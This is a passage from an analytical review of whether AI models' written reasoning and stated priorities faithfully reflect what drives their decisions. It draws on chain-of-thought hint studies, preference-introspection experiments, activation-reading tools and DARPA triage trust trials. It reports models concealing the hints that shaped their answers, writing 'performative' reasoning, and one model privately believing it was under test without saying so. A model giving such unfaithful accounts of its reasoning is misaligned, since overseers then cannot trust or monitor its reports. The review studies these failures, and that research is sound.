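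Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman drew attention to this problem in 2023 by showing that language models frequently based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their reasoning (recounted in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test, using six kinds of hint, on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models often disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it, and training that rewarded only correct answers increased disclosure at first but soon stopped helping. The Anthropic researchers concluded that reading a chain of thought can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

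Rates like these depend heavily on which cases count. *CRoS* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Suppose a model gets 400 questions right, a hint switches its answer on 100 of them, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 30 of those. The rate is 30%, and the other 300 questions don't count because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, so that the model is unlikely to land on the hinted answer by luck.

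*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* instead used the hint "I think the answer is", followed by the correct answer and "but I'm not sure". It kept cases where a wrong answer became right and the reasoning never referred to the hint. This is a sensible way to collect examples of unfaithful reasoning, but it would be a poor way to estimate how common they are.

The reported rate of acknowledgement also depends on how a study defines it. A study that counts every mention of a cue will report a higher rate than one that requires the reasoning to credit the cue. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a language model to sort each chain of thought into one of three categories: it never mentions the hint, it mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it, or it uses the hint as a reason. A chain of thought that says "the user mentions C" and then argues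 for C on the merits falls into the second category. If the hint in fact produced the answer, that chain of thought mentions the hint without disclosing its influence.

The largest set of recent figures comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which covers 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. These models write a long stretch of "thinking" first and then a shorter answer for the user, and the study checked both for an acknowledgement of the hint:

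| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking acknowledges the hint** | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in about 33%. This is probably the most important result in this area for an evaluator, because a user would normally read the answer as the model's explanation. For some models and some kinds of hint, the thinking acknowledged the hint and the answer left it out more than 90% of the time.

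The difference between the 88% and Anthropic's figures from a year earlier doesn't establish that reasoning has become more faithful, because the two studies used different models and hints and may not have counted acknowledgements in the same way.

Like the medic's test pairs, cue tests also can't reveal a consideration that the tester never thought to vary, such as a casualty's accent. A rationale that mentions the cue can still be wrong about everything else. Most of these studies use questions with a right answer and cues that suggest an answer, so it is uncertain how well the rates apply to choices between values.

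### Editing the reasoning

A different kind of test checks whether the model used its chain of thought at all. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt shapes the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer, so the chain of thought may look plausible but no longer represents the computation.

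To test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, researchers can edit the text, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and have the model answer from the edited version. If the answer never changes, the model was not relying on what it wrote. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests in 2023. They found, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, that models differ widely in how much they rely on their own reasoning, and that this reasoning seems to become less faithful as models get larger and more capable. Newer methods work without editing the text. One removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measures the effect on its prediction. Another, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the reasoning.

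How closely a model's written reasoning matches what drove its answer seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning is often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews research that found models rely more on their written reasoning when the problem takes more computation and when they have been trained to reason.

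This is discouraging for triage rationales. A model may need written steps to do a long calculation, but it probably doesn't need them to choose between two casualties on two or three attributes. A capable model could choose casualty A from the prompt alone and then write a paragraph about severity, even if severity didn't drive the choice.

The newest models may depend even less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results suggest that more of what drives a decision could go unwritten, though neither is a disclosure rate like those above.

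A rationale can pass an editing test and still omit part of what drove the decision. Suppose a triage model favours comrades, and this tendency makes it write at length about the symptoms of patient B, a comrade. That text then leads it to treat B first. If a tester deletes the symptoms, the model switches to A, so the text did influence the decision, and the reasoning looks faithful by the standard of information flow. But the rationale leaves out unit membership, and a medic who believed it would wrongly predict how the model would treat the next comrade with mild symptoms. A cue test on unit membership would catch the omission, so it is worth running both kinds of test.

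### Comparing stated priorities with estimated ones

A statement about which attributes a system prioritises covers many decisions, so a tester can check it against many of them. The tester estimates the priorities implied by the system's choices and then compares them with the priorities the system states.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate what drove a decision. The researchers described eight patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). For each of the 28 possible pairs, the participant chose which patient would get a single kidney. The researchers ran each language model 30 times and compared the results with the choices of 289 people. They ranked the patients by win rate, the share of a patient's seven pairings in which that patient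 got the kidney.

The ranking shows how a model trades one attribute against another. If age always decides, every young patient beats all four old ones, winning at least four of seven contests (57%), and no old patient can win more than three (43%). Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People gave more weight to age than to drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

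Suppose one of the DeepSeek models displayed the rationale "I balanced the patient's age against health and drinking". Nothing in the 28 choices would support this, because neither health nor drinking ever outweighed age. The age gap had more weight than the other two attributes combined, though the choices don't show how much more. With a smaller gap, such as 30 versus 35, the same model might have chosen based on drinking.

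When the patients differed in only one attribute, most models agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking. Disagreements over priorities emerged only when attributes conflicted, so the test pairs need to contain trade-offs. Models also gave the same answer nearly every time. In a related set of 14 choices, the less common answer made up between 0.2% and 6% of each model's responses, compared with 17% of people's. Because the models' answers vary so little, the tester has to vary the patients to find the point where a model switches, as in the medic's search for w.

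Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, carried out the full comparison for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth, who was buying a condo. They gave each decision-maker random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and used the weights to work out 50 choices for each. Then they trained the models on these 5,000 choices without showing them the weights.

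To see which weights the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices for each decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate weights from either-or choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model.

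This is convincing because the weights were random, so a model relying on the fact that most people like high ceilings would do no better than chance. The original models, without the extra training, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. The questions came in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated ones. As a rough guide, if both sets of weights followed a bell curve around zero, a stated preference would match the direction of the estimated preference about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each stated weight was also an average over ten answers, and a single answer shown to an evaluator might be less accurate.

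Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights correctly for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, where the models relied on their own assumptions about what each would like, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. These gains are probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants systems to display their priorities, although the models are now old and the choices were mostly about things like condos and refrigerators.

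*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but raises an objection that Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge. The training might have taught the models a fact about themselves along with the preference. When asked, a model could recall that fact without access to the process that makes its decisions.

Retrieval might be good enough for the medic. If the stored fact is correct, it will help her forecast the model's next choice however the model learned it. But the fact could stop matching the weights, for instance if later training changed how the model chooses but not how it describes itself. A retrieved fact also wouldn't help with a decision that had an unusual cause. Someone who relies on stated priorities therefore needs to compare them with the model's choices again whenever the model changes.

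Stated and estimated priorities can also differ because the test measures a quality differently from how the statement defines it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. The average match was close to zero when the researchers used features of the text to stand in for each quality, but positive when they used other participants' impressions of the responses. The same could happen with triage software. If the software scores severity as risk of death but the tester measures it as pain, an accurate statement that severity comes first will look false.

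### Reading the model's internal activity

All of these tests examine what a model writes and chooses. Researchers can also look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose for fictitious characters with hidden weights. With enough of this training, the models could come to report the weights accurately without being trained to report them. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the network contributed when the model chose and when it described its weights. The two patterns were significantly more alike in models whose reports were accurate than in models whose reports were not. This is some evidence that accurate reports use the same mechanisms as the decisions. The comparison also offers a test of faithfulness that doesn't require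 knowing the true weights or reading the report, although Atkinson and colleagues claim this only for their restricted setting.

Researchers have also tried to translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a description and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers used independent methods to corroborate such findings.

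Descriptions of a model's activations could fill the biggest gap in cue tests, which is that testers can miss cues they don't think to vary. For example, a description might mention a casualty's accent when the tester would never have thought to vary it. But a language model writes these descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training does not explicitly reward faithful or even understandable ones, so the descriptions need testing just as stated rationales do.

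Simpler tools, which read individual concepts from the middle layers of a network, also have problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report improving one such tool, mostly by discarding the data that produce poor readings and filtering out spurious words. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus from fully explaining how models work to methods that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey writes that methods that monitor models by inspecting activations directly still need improving and evaluating, and that this is more urgent now that models may put less of their thinking into words. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026)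 is cautious about monitoring in general, noting that many techniques are new and their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

In the triage case, if the prompt mentions that B belongs to the medic's unit, the activations will almost certainly contain some trace of this, even if it doesn't affect the decision. To show that it does affect the decision, researchers would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the model then treats A first.

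## Triage experiments with and without explanations

Even a faithful rationale is useful to an evaluator only if it helps her tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. Measuring that benefit requires knowing how well people do without rationales. The experiments in DARPA's triage programme mostly address this baseline, because participants judged systems by their decisions. The most direct test of adding explanations is a pilot study with civilians, and its results are more ambiguous than its abstract suggests.

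### Shared values as a ground for trust

Park and colleagues cite Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), who studied how social trust and perceptions of risks and benefits relate to "salient value similarity", the sense that someone shares the values that matter to the issue at hand. They also cite *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (2008), which treats the two kinds of trust as separate influences on whether risk communication works.

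Smith and colleagues mention goal congruence, or wanting the same outcome, as a classic reason to delegate to another person. They argue that people can't rely on it when delegating to software, because they can't see how the software works.

People can be mistaken in thinking that someone shares their values. DARPA's In the Moment programme therefore tries to measure how similar the values actually are, and then tests whether trust increases with that similarity.

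### How In the Moment works

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for software that could make triage decisions without human supervision. In one of its examples, a colonel in charge of a combat hospital would want the software to decide as she would, because she would probably be held responsible for its decisions.

McVay and colleagues describe how the evaluation works:

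1. A participant answers a series of *probes*, which are triage questions designed so that each choice reveals something about an attribute.
2. The researchers estimate her level on the attribute and find the available settings closest to it and furthest from it.
3. They show her decisions from software with the closest setting (the aligned system), software with the furthest setting (the misaligned system), and a baseline system.
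4. She rates how much she trusts each decision-maker.
5. She chooses between decision-makers to delegate to, including between the aligned system and the baseline.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the available settings for affiliation focus are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a medic's answers put her at 0.8. Her aligned system is the one set to 0.9, and her misaligned system is the one set to 0.1. For a medic at 0.2, the 0.1 system would be aligned and the 0.9 system misaligned. This is a good feature of the design, because a system that simply made better medical decisions would not be the aligned one for every medic. The baseline has no information about the attribute, and DARPA suggested making it by switching off the part of the software that handles the attribute. The programme's software makes its choices in several ways, including Kitware's scoring method.

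The evaluation used four attributes. Merit focus and affiliation focus, described earlier, concern which patients get priority. *Personal safety* is how much someone prioritises her own safety when triage puts her in danger. *Search or stay* is how strongly she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has already found.

To guard against some biases, DARPA barred the contractor running the evaluation from also measuring the attributes or building the software. It wanted the triage professionals to compare an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human without knowing which was which. In a UK trial in October 2025 that used the programme's methods, Dstl waited until after the exercise to tell participants that the "medic" they had been judging was an AI.

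Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. Hiding whether the decision-maker is a human or software avoids both effects, but the experiment then can't show whether a medic would still delegate once she knew it was software. Blinding also makes some rationales hard to test, because a screen that read "Affiliation: weight 0.2" would reveal that the decision-maker was software, although a sentence of reasons might not.

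### What participants saw

The programme's evaluators planned from the start to show decisions. Seawaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values*, a reposted company announcement about one of the contracts, describes experts judging "a record of decisions in difficult scenarios". Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) state in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that participants in their studies for the programme saw neither attribute scores nor explanations, even though one of the systems, a language model, could write justifications for its recommendations.

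McVay and colleagues likewise list only AI decisions, and no reasons for them, as what participants saw before the trust rating. Their results are therefore probably evidence about what medics can tell from decisions alone.

### A link that took several attempts to find

Cohn and colleagues report a sequence of studies that mostly used two other attributes: how far a medic tries to save the largest number of lives, and how far she favours patients who will recover with a good quality of life. They treated a person's attribute as a distribution, to capture how consistently she acts on it as well as her average tendency. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare her distribution with a system's. This measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

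The researchers used distributions because single-number targets had produced alignment scores that could hardly predict anything. In an early internal test of those targets, most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale that went up to 1, even when the researchers had written a system's decisions to be an ideal match for the target.

Distributions can hide where two decision-makers differ. If a medic favours saving more lives only in the first six of twelve cases, and a system does so only in the last six, their distributions could be identical although they disagree every time. DARPA had asked for something stricter than matching distributions, namely software that shows the same attributes as the human in the same contexts.

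In the first structured test of whether alignment predicted trust, 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics judged the systems. Alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues thought the measurement was part of the reason. They used about 12 probes per attribute, but their preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. Participants also often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their usual strategies.

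For the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios to six probes, changed how they estimated the distributions, and added a standard score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. They also showed participants the options the system had rejected. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. When the researchers rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger reference group, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

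The rescoring should count for less than a new experiment. A noisy measure weakens correlations, so a better one may well have uncovered a real link. But the researchers developed the new method after the old one had disappointed them, and trying more analyses makes a chance result more likely.

The changes to the display may matter more for rationales. Severity scores and rejected options help an evaluator see what the system gave up, which a trade-off justification would also include, but not why it accepted the loss. The researchers changed the probes and the scoring at the same time as the display, so we can't tell which change helped participants recognise systems like themselves.

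### Results with military medics

McVay and colleagues' study is stronger because it tested different attributes and measured alignment on several attributes together as well as on each one alone. They recruited 75 service members, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64.

The correlation between alignment score and trust was 0.22 for single attributes (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 for several attributes together (256 ratings from 64 people). Both were statistically significant. Squaring either one gives about 0.05, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variance in trust.

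These correlations measure discrimination, since adding the same amount to every rating would not change them. Suppose half the ratings were of aligned systems and half of misaligned ones. A correlation of 0.22 would then mean that the average rating was about 0.45 standard deviations higher for aligned systems than for misaligned ones. If you picked one rating of each kind at random, the aligned system would have the higher rating about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if trust were unrelated to alignment.

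The delegation results look much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit increase in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75.

Ratings can correlate only weakly with alignment even when most participants choose the more closely aligned system. Some medics give high ratings to everyone and others to no one, which adds variation unrelated to alignment. That variation cancels out when one medic compares two systems. A forced choice also counts slight and strong preferences equally, so a medic who would rate the systems 3.1 and 3.0 still counts fully towards the 85%. We can infer from the 85% that participants could usually detect which system was closer to them, but not how many would have refused both.

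DARPA's call for proposals originally set a preliminary second-phase target for delegation of 85% in its table of goals and 80% in its text, and the delegation result meets both. For the link between alignment and trust ratings, the preliminary target was an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. Differences in the spread of the two measures lower an intraclass correlation but not an ordinary one, so the intraclass correlation is normally no higher. An ordinary correlation of 0.23 suggests that the programme was still well short of its goal for trust, unless DARPA had changed that goal.

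The attribute scores were probably meaningful, despite their weak link with trust. McVay and colleagues also put participants in an open-ended virtual reality exercise, where the attribute assessment predicted behaviour such as the order in which they treated casualties and their evacuation decisions.

Other researchers have published on the same idea. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented a short conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, in May. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article, followed in October. It covers decisions that have no single right answer, such as medical triage, and, as its title indicates, links alignment to both trust and delegation.

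Medics see only a few of each system's choices, so a correct statement of its priorities might widen the gap in trust between systems. Testing whether people would use the statement this way requires an experiment that varies the rationale.

### The pilot study that varied explanations

Smith and colleagues ran such an experiment as part of the same programme, with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. They chose untrained people to see how trust forms without expertise.

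Participants worked through four triage scenarios. After each one, they read about a synthetic decision-maker facing a similar case. In one pair, for example, the first option in both scenarios was to treat a child who would have a better quality of life as a result, but the injury, its cause and the child's gender differed. The researchers changed these details so that participants wouldn't immediately recognise the choice.

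The decision-maker made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that could open explanations with a button, a group that saw them by default, or a group that received none. Participants then rated the decision-maker on a five-point scale.

The researchers analysed the ratings with an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the odds of giving a higher rating. It allowed for the fact that each person gave several ratings. Three of its results stand out:

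- When explanations were behind a button, making the same choice as the participant multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.87 (p = .02).
- When the decision-maker made the opposite choice, having no explanation multiplied the odds by 0.64 compared with having one behind a button (p = .10).
- Also for opposite choices, displaying the explanation instead of hiding it behind a button multiplied the odds by 0.94 (p = .82).

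People trusted a system more when it made the same choice they did, which fits the results with medics. The evidence that explanations raised trust at all is weak. The estimated effect is positive, but with a p-value of .10, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if explanations had no effect. Smith and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis that explanations raise trust as supported, because ratings were lowest without explanations.

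Displaying the text worked no better than leaving it behind a button. Perhaps most people pressed the button, so both groups read the same thing. Or perhaps knowing that an explanation existed reassured people without their having to read it, which would be evidence against the idea that people learn about a system's values from its reasons. Smith and colleagues don't report how many people pressed the button, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

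### Did explanations help more when people agreed?

Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the AI, and so "reinforce rather than create trust". If that were right, explanations would help participants tell aligned systems from misaligned ones, because they would raise trust more in the aligned ones.

The regression's own estimates point the other way. They are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so effects can be added together. A difference of 0.63, for instance, multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Setting trust at 0 for a decision-maker that made the opposite choice and had its explanation behind a button, the estimates for all six combinations are:

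| | Opposite choice | Same choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Explanation displayed | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| No explanation | −0.45 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The 0.52, for example, is 0.63 for making the same choice, minus 0.45 for having no explanation, plus 0.34 for the *interaction*, which is the extra effect of the two together.

Compared with putting the explanation behind a button, removing it lowered the log-odds of a favourable rating by 0.45 when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, but by only 0.11 when it agreed. Suppose a typical participant had a 50% chance of favourably rating a decision-maker that disagreed with her when its explanation was behind a button. Removing the explanation would lower that chance to 39%. For a decision-maker that agreed with her, the chance would fall only from 65% to 63%.

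At face value, explanations mainly made people more forgiving of systems that had chosen differently from them. Ratings of aligned and misaligned systems differed most when people saw no explanation. To the extent that these ratings measure people's judgement, the explanations would have distorted it by the definition used here.

But the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The interaction of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.37, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 1.07. The true figure could be zero, or negative enough to support Smith and colleagues' reading, so the pilot doesn't show whether explanations help or harm discrimination. A study with this standard error would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if its true size were about 1.04, which is much larger than the estimated effect of agreement itself.

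Some of the study's other figures do lean towards the authors' claim. Smith and colleagues also calculated the correlation between trust and alignment separately for participants from Reddit and from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks:

| | Reddit | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 0.166 (73 people) | 0.103 (12 people) |
| Explanation displayed | 0.177 (67 people) | 0.248 (14 people) |
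| No explanation | 0.122 (78 people) | 0.266 (19 people) |

On Reddit, trust correlated slightly more strongly with alignment when there was an explanation, but on MTurk the correlation was strongest when there was none. The Reddit sample is much larger and deserves more weight, but the difference between 0.177 and 0.122 could easily be due to chance. The published p-values also match a calculation that treats each person's eight ratings as independent, which makes the correlations look more precise than they are.

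Even a clear difference on Reddit would not have confirmed that explanations help most when people agree, because a correlation can rise either when people trust aligned systems more or when they trust misaligned ones less. Either change would help people tell the two kinds of system apart, but only the first would fit the claim that explanations reinforce existing trust.

Smith and colleagues also predicted that trust would be highest when people both agreed with the system and got an explanation, but they found "no clear support" for this.

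### What the pilot could measure

A larger sample would not have fixed the study's measure of alignment, which was all or nothing and depended on a single choice in a similar case. A participant who treated the child in her own scenario might have treated the other casualty in the system's scenario, because the injuries were different. If the system treated the child, the researchers would have recorded it as aligned with her even though she would have rejected its choice. Such errors would tend to make alignment look less important than it is.

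The trust rating may have had the opposite effect, because some of its statements were about whether the system matched the participant's own approach. A participant who has just seen the system make the same choice she did will naturally agree that it matches her approach, whether or not she would trust it with a patient. The link between alignment and "trust" is therefore partly automatic.

Far more participants came from Reddit (218) than from MTurk (45). All were lay people, who may find it hard to judge whether a medical reason is sound. Smith and colleagues warn that people without expertise may dismiss an explanation, misunderstand it or trust it too much. A combat medic might notice that "he will survive a ten-minute wait" is wrong for a particular wound and lower her rating.

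Smith and colleagues do not report the wording of the explanations, which is the study's biggest gap on the question of rationales. The study can't separate the effects of attribute priorities from those of trade-off justifications, and its participants may have seen neither. It also can't separate dislike of the choice from dislike of the reason, whereas Park and colleagues could because they varied the two independently.

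A better test would combine the two designs. In the Moment already has a way to measure each medic's attributes and build systems that match or oppose them. Researchers could show each medic both kinds of system, first with decisions alone and then, for new cases, with a faithful rationale of known wording. They would compare the gap between her ratings of the two systems across the two conditions, and let her refuse to delegate to either. Using the same people in every condition would also greatly reduce the number of participants needed. With the pilot's design, researchers would need roughly 2,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.34, and not that many combat medics are available.

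Among their future directions, McVay and colleagues ask whether systems built with their approach could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between different courses of action.

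## Studies of which reasons people prefer

The triage pilot did not settle whether explanations help people judge a system, but several other studies have examined which reasons people prefer. In an online experiment, Park and colleagues asked 121 people in the US and the UK which AI adviser they would want to use, and other researchers have asked what kinds of explanation people would like. This work is good evidence that people want reasons, but much weaker evidence that reasons help people recognise a system that shares their values.

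### Three advisers from one questionnaire

Each participant first completed a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard survey in the psychology of values. Each item describes a person who holds some value, and the participant rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to her. Her score for a value is her average rating on the items for that value minus her average rating on all 21 items.

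Park and colleagues used these scores to infer which option each participant favoured in eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the participant's best friend Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party, which she has planned for months. The participant is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday, so she can go to the party or stay home and prepare. The dilemma sets benevolence (care for people close to her) against achievement (personal success). GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, one for each pairing of a decision with a value. A participant who scored higher on benevolence would see the first three:

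| Recommendation | Reason | Role for this participant |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya has trusted you with how vulnerable she feels, and a close friend should stand beside her | Aligned on both |
| Go to the party | Turning up shows that you can perform under pressure and keep your commitments | Aligned on the decision only |
| Stay home | You would be too depleted to be warm, so caring for Maya means reaching out when you can give her real attention | Aligned on the reasons only |
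| Stay home | The presentation tests your competence, and rest and focus will protect your results | Not shown |

A participant who scored higher on achievement would get the last reply from the adviser aligned on both, and would never see the first. Each adviser had a colour and kept the same role through all eight dilemmas, so participants could learn how each one decided and argued. However, the researchers assigned every recommendation in advance, so none of them resulted from the stated reasons.

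### Whom people would ask

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the adviser aligned on both 31% of the time, and the decision-only adviser 29% of the time.

The reasons-only and decision-only advisers differ in both their reasons and their decisions, so the gap of 10.1 percentage points between them could come from either. Comparisons with the third adviser separate the two effects. With the decision held fixed, changing the reasons from misaligned to aligned made no detectable difference (+1.9 points, 95% confidence interval −3.7 to 7.2, p = .54). With the reasons held fixed, changing the decision from aligned to misaligned added 8.3 points (p = .006). Nearly all of the reasons-only adviser's lead therefore came from recommending the option that the participant's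 values supposedly counted against, so the lead does not show that people care more about an adviser's reasons than about its decisions.

The reasons may have had little effect partly because people didn't notice the differences between them. Before the main experiment, annotators compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), their average rating was only 3.02. A language model had rated every such pair in the final eight dilemmas at 4 or 5. The annotators could usually name the value behind a single reply when asked, but participants choosing an adviser had no particular reason to look for it.

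Park and colleagues suggest that people want to hear alternatives argued from their own values. The reasons-only adviser would then act as a devil's advocate who shares the person's priorities. But the researchers acknowledge that they recorded only which adviser people chose, so they can't establish that anyone was looking for another point of view.

A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser that recommended what they already wanted to do. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that the questionnaire favoured, and the third, the reasons-only adviser, recommended the other option. If participants leaned towards that other option 40% of the time, the reasons-only adviser would receive all of those choices, and the other two would split the remaining 60% evenly. The resulting shares of 40%, 30% and 30% are almost exactly what happened.

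A figure of 40% is plausible, because the researchers picked dilemmas on which thoughtful people could disagree, and a questionnaire about general values only roughly predicts what a burned-out person will do about one party.

The make-up of the sample also fits this explanation. Of the 121 participants, 107 (88%) put concern for others above self-interest. In the four dilemmas where the two conflicted, the reasons-only adviser therefore gave most participants unselfish reasons for the self-interested option. For example, it recommended taking a well-paid job at an ethically questionable company to push for better conduct from inside. The preference for the reasons-only adviser was stronger in these four dilemmas. Participants may have liked hearing that the option they wanted was also kind, or they may simply have preferred that option.

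A fourth adviser, misaligned on both the decision and the reasons, would help to settle this. If people chose by the decision alone, the reasons-only adviser would drop from first place to joint last, with 20% each for it and the fourth adviser and 30% for each of the other two. If people wanted alternatives argued from their own values, the reasons-only adviser would stay well ahead of the fourth.

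The experiment had no adviser that differed from participants in both its decisions and its reasons, so it also can't show how well people recognise that they should reject one. A medic most needs to reject software of this kind. The experiment also had no condition in which people saw the decisions without reasons, so it can't show whether reading the reasons changed anyone's view of an adviser.

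### Choosing an adviser for new tasks

In the next part, participants considered six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and screening job applicants. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends asking for advice and chose whether to write the reply themselves or have an adviser draft it.

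Participants did not see what any adviser would say about these tasks. This puts them in a position closer to that of an evaluator of triage software, who has to predict a system's behaviour from its earlier decisions and reasons. The shares for each adviser below leave out people who chose none:

| What the adviser would do | Aligned on both | Reasons only | Decision only | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
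| Give advice on a personal message | 41% | 29% | 30% | 11% |
| Give advice on a decision about other people | 34% | 36% | 30% | 13% |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 38% | 29% | 32% | 27% |
| Send a personal message itself | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Make a decision about other people itself | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

Compared with the first part, preference moved 12.9 points from the reasons-only adviser towards the one aligned on both (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 20.6). The adviser aligned on both then led by 6.0 points, but this lead was not statistically significant, so the earlier preference disappeared without clearly reversing.

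Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when they consider giving it a task. They add that the two parts also differed in their tasks and in what participants could see, so the advisers' greater autonomy may not have caused the change. The simpler explanation also works here, because participants could no longer see the recommendations and so couldn't choose the reasons-only adviser for backing the option they wanted. Its advantage would have disappeared even if people cared about reasons and decisions as much as before. The instructions also offered a recap of each adviser's decisions, which may have drawn attention to them.

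After reading 24 decisions with reasons attached, participants who were willing to let an adviser act alone split almost evenly among the three advisers, even though a mismatch could do the most damage in that role. If autonomy made people care more about alignment, the fully aligned adviser should have had its biggest lead there. The even split is the experiment's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that reasons help people decide what to delegate. Participants may have thought that the differences didn't matter for these tasks, which were hypothetical.

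The rate at which people refused all three advisers did rise with autonomy, from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. These rates are directly comparable because both questions concerned the same six tasks.

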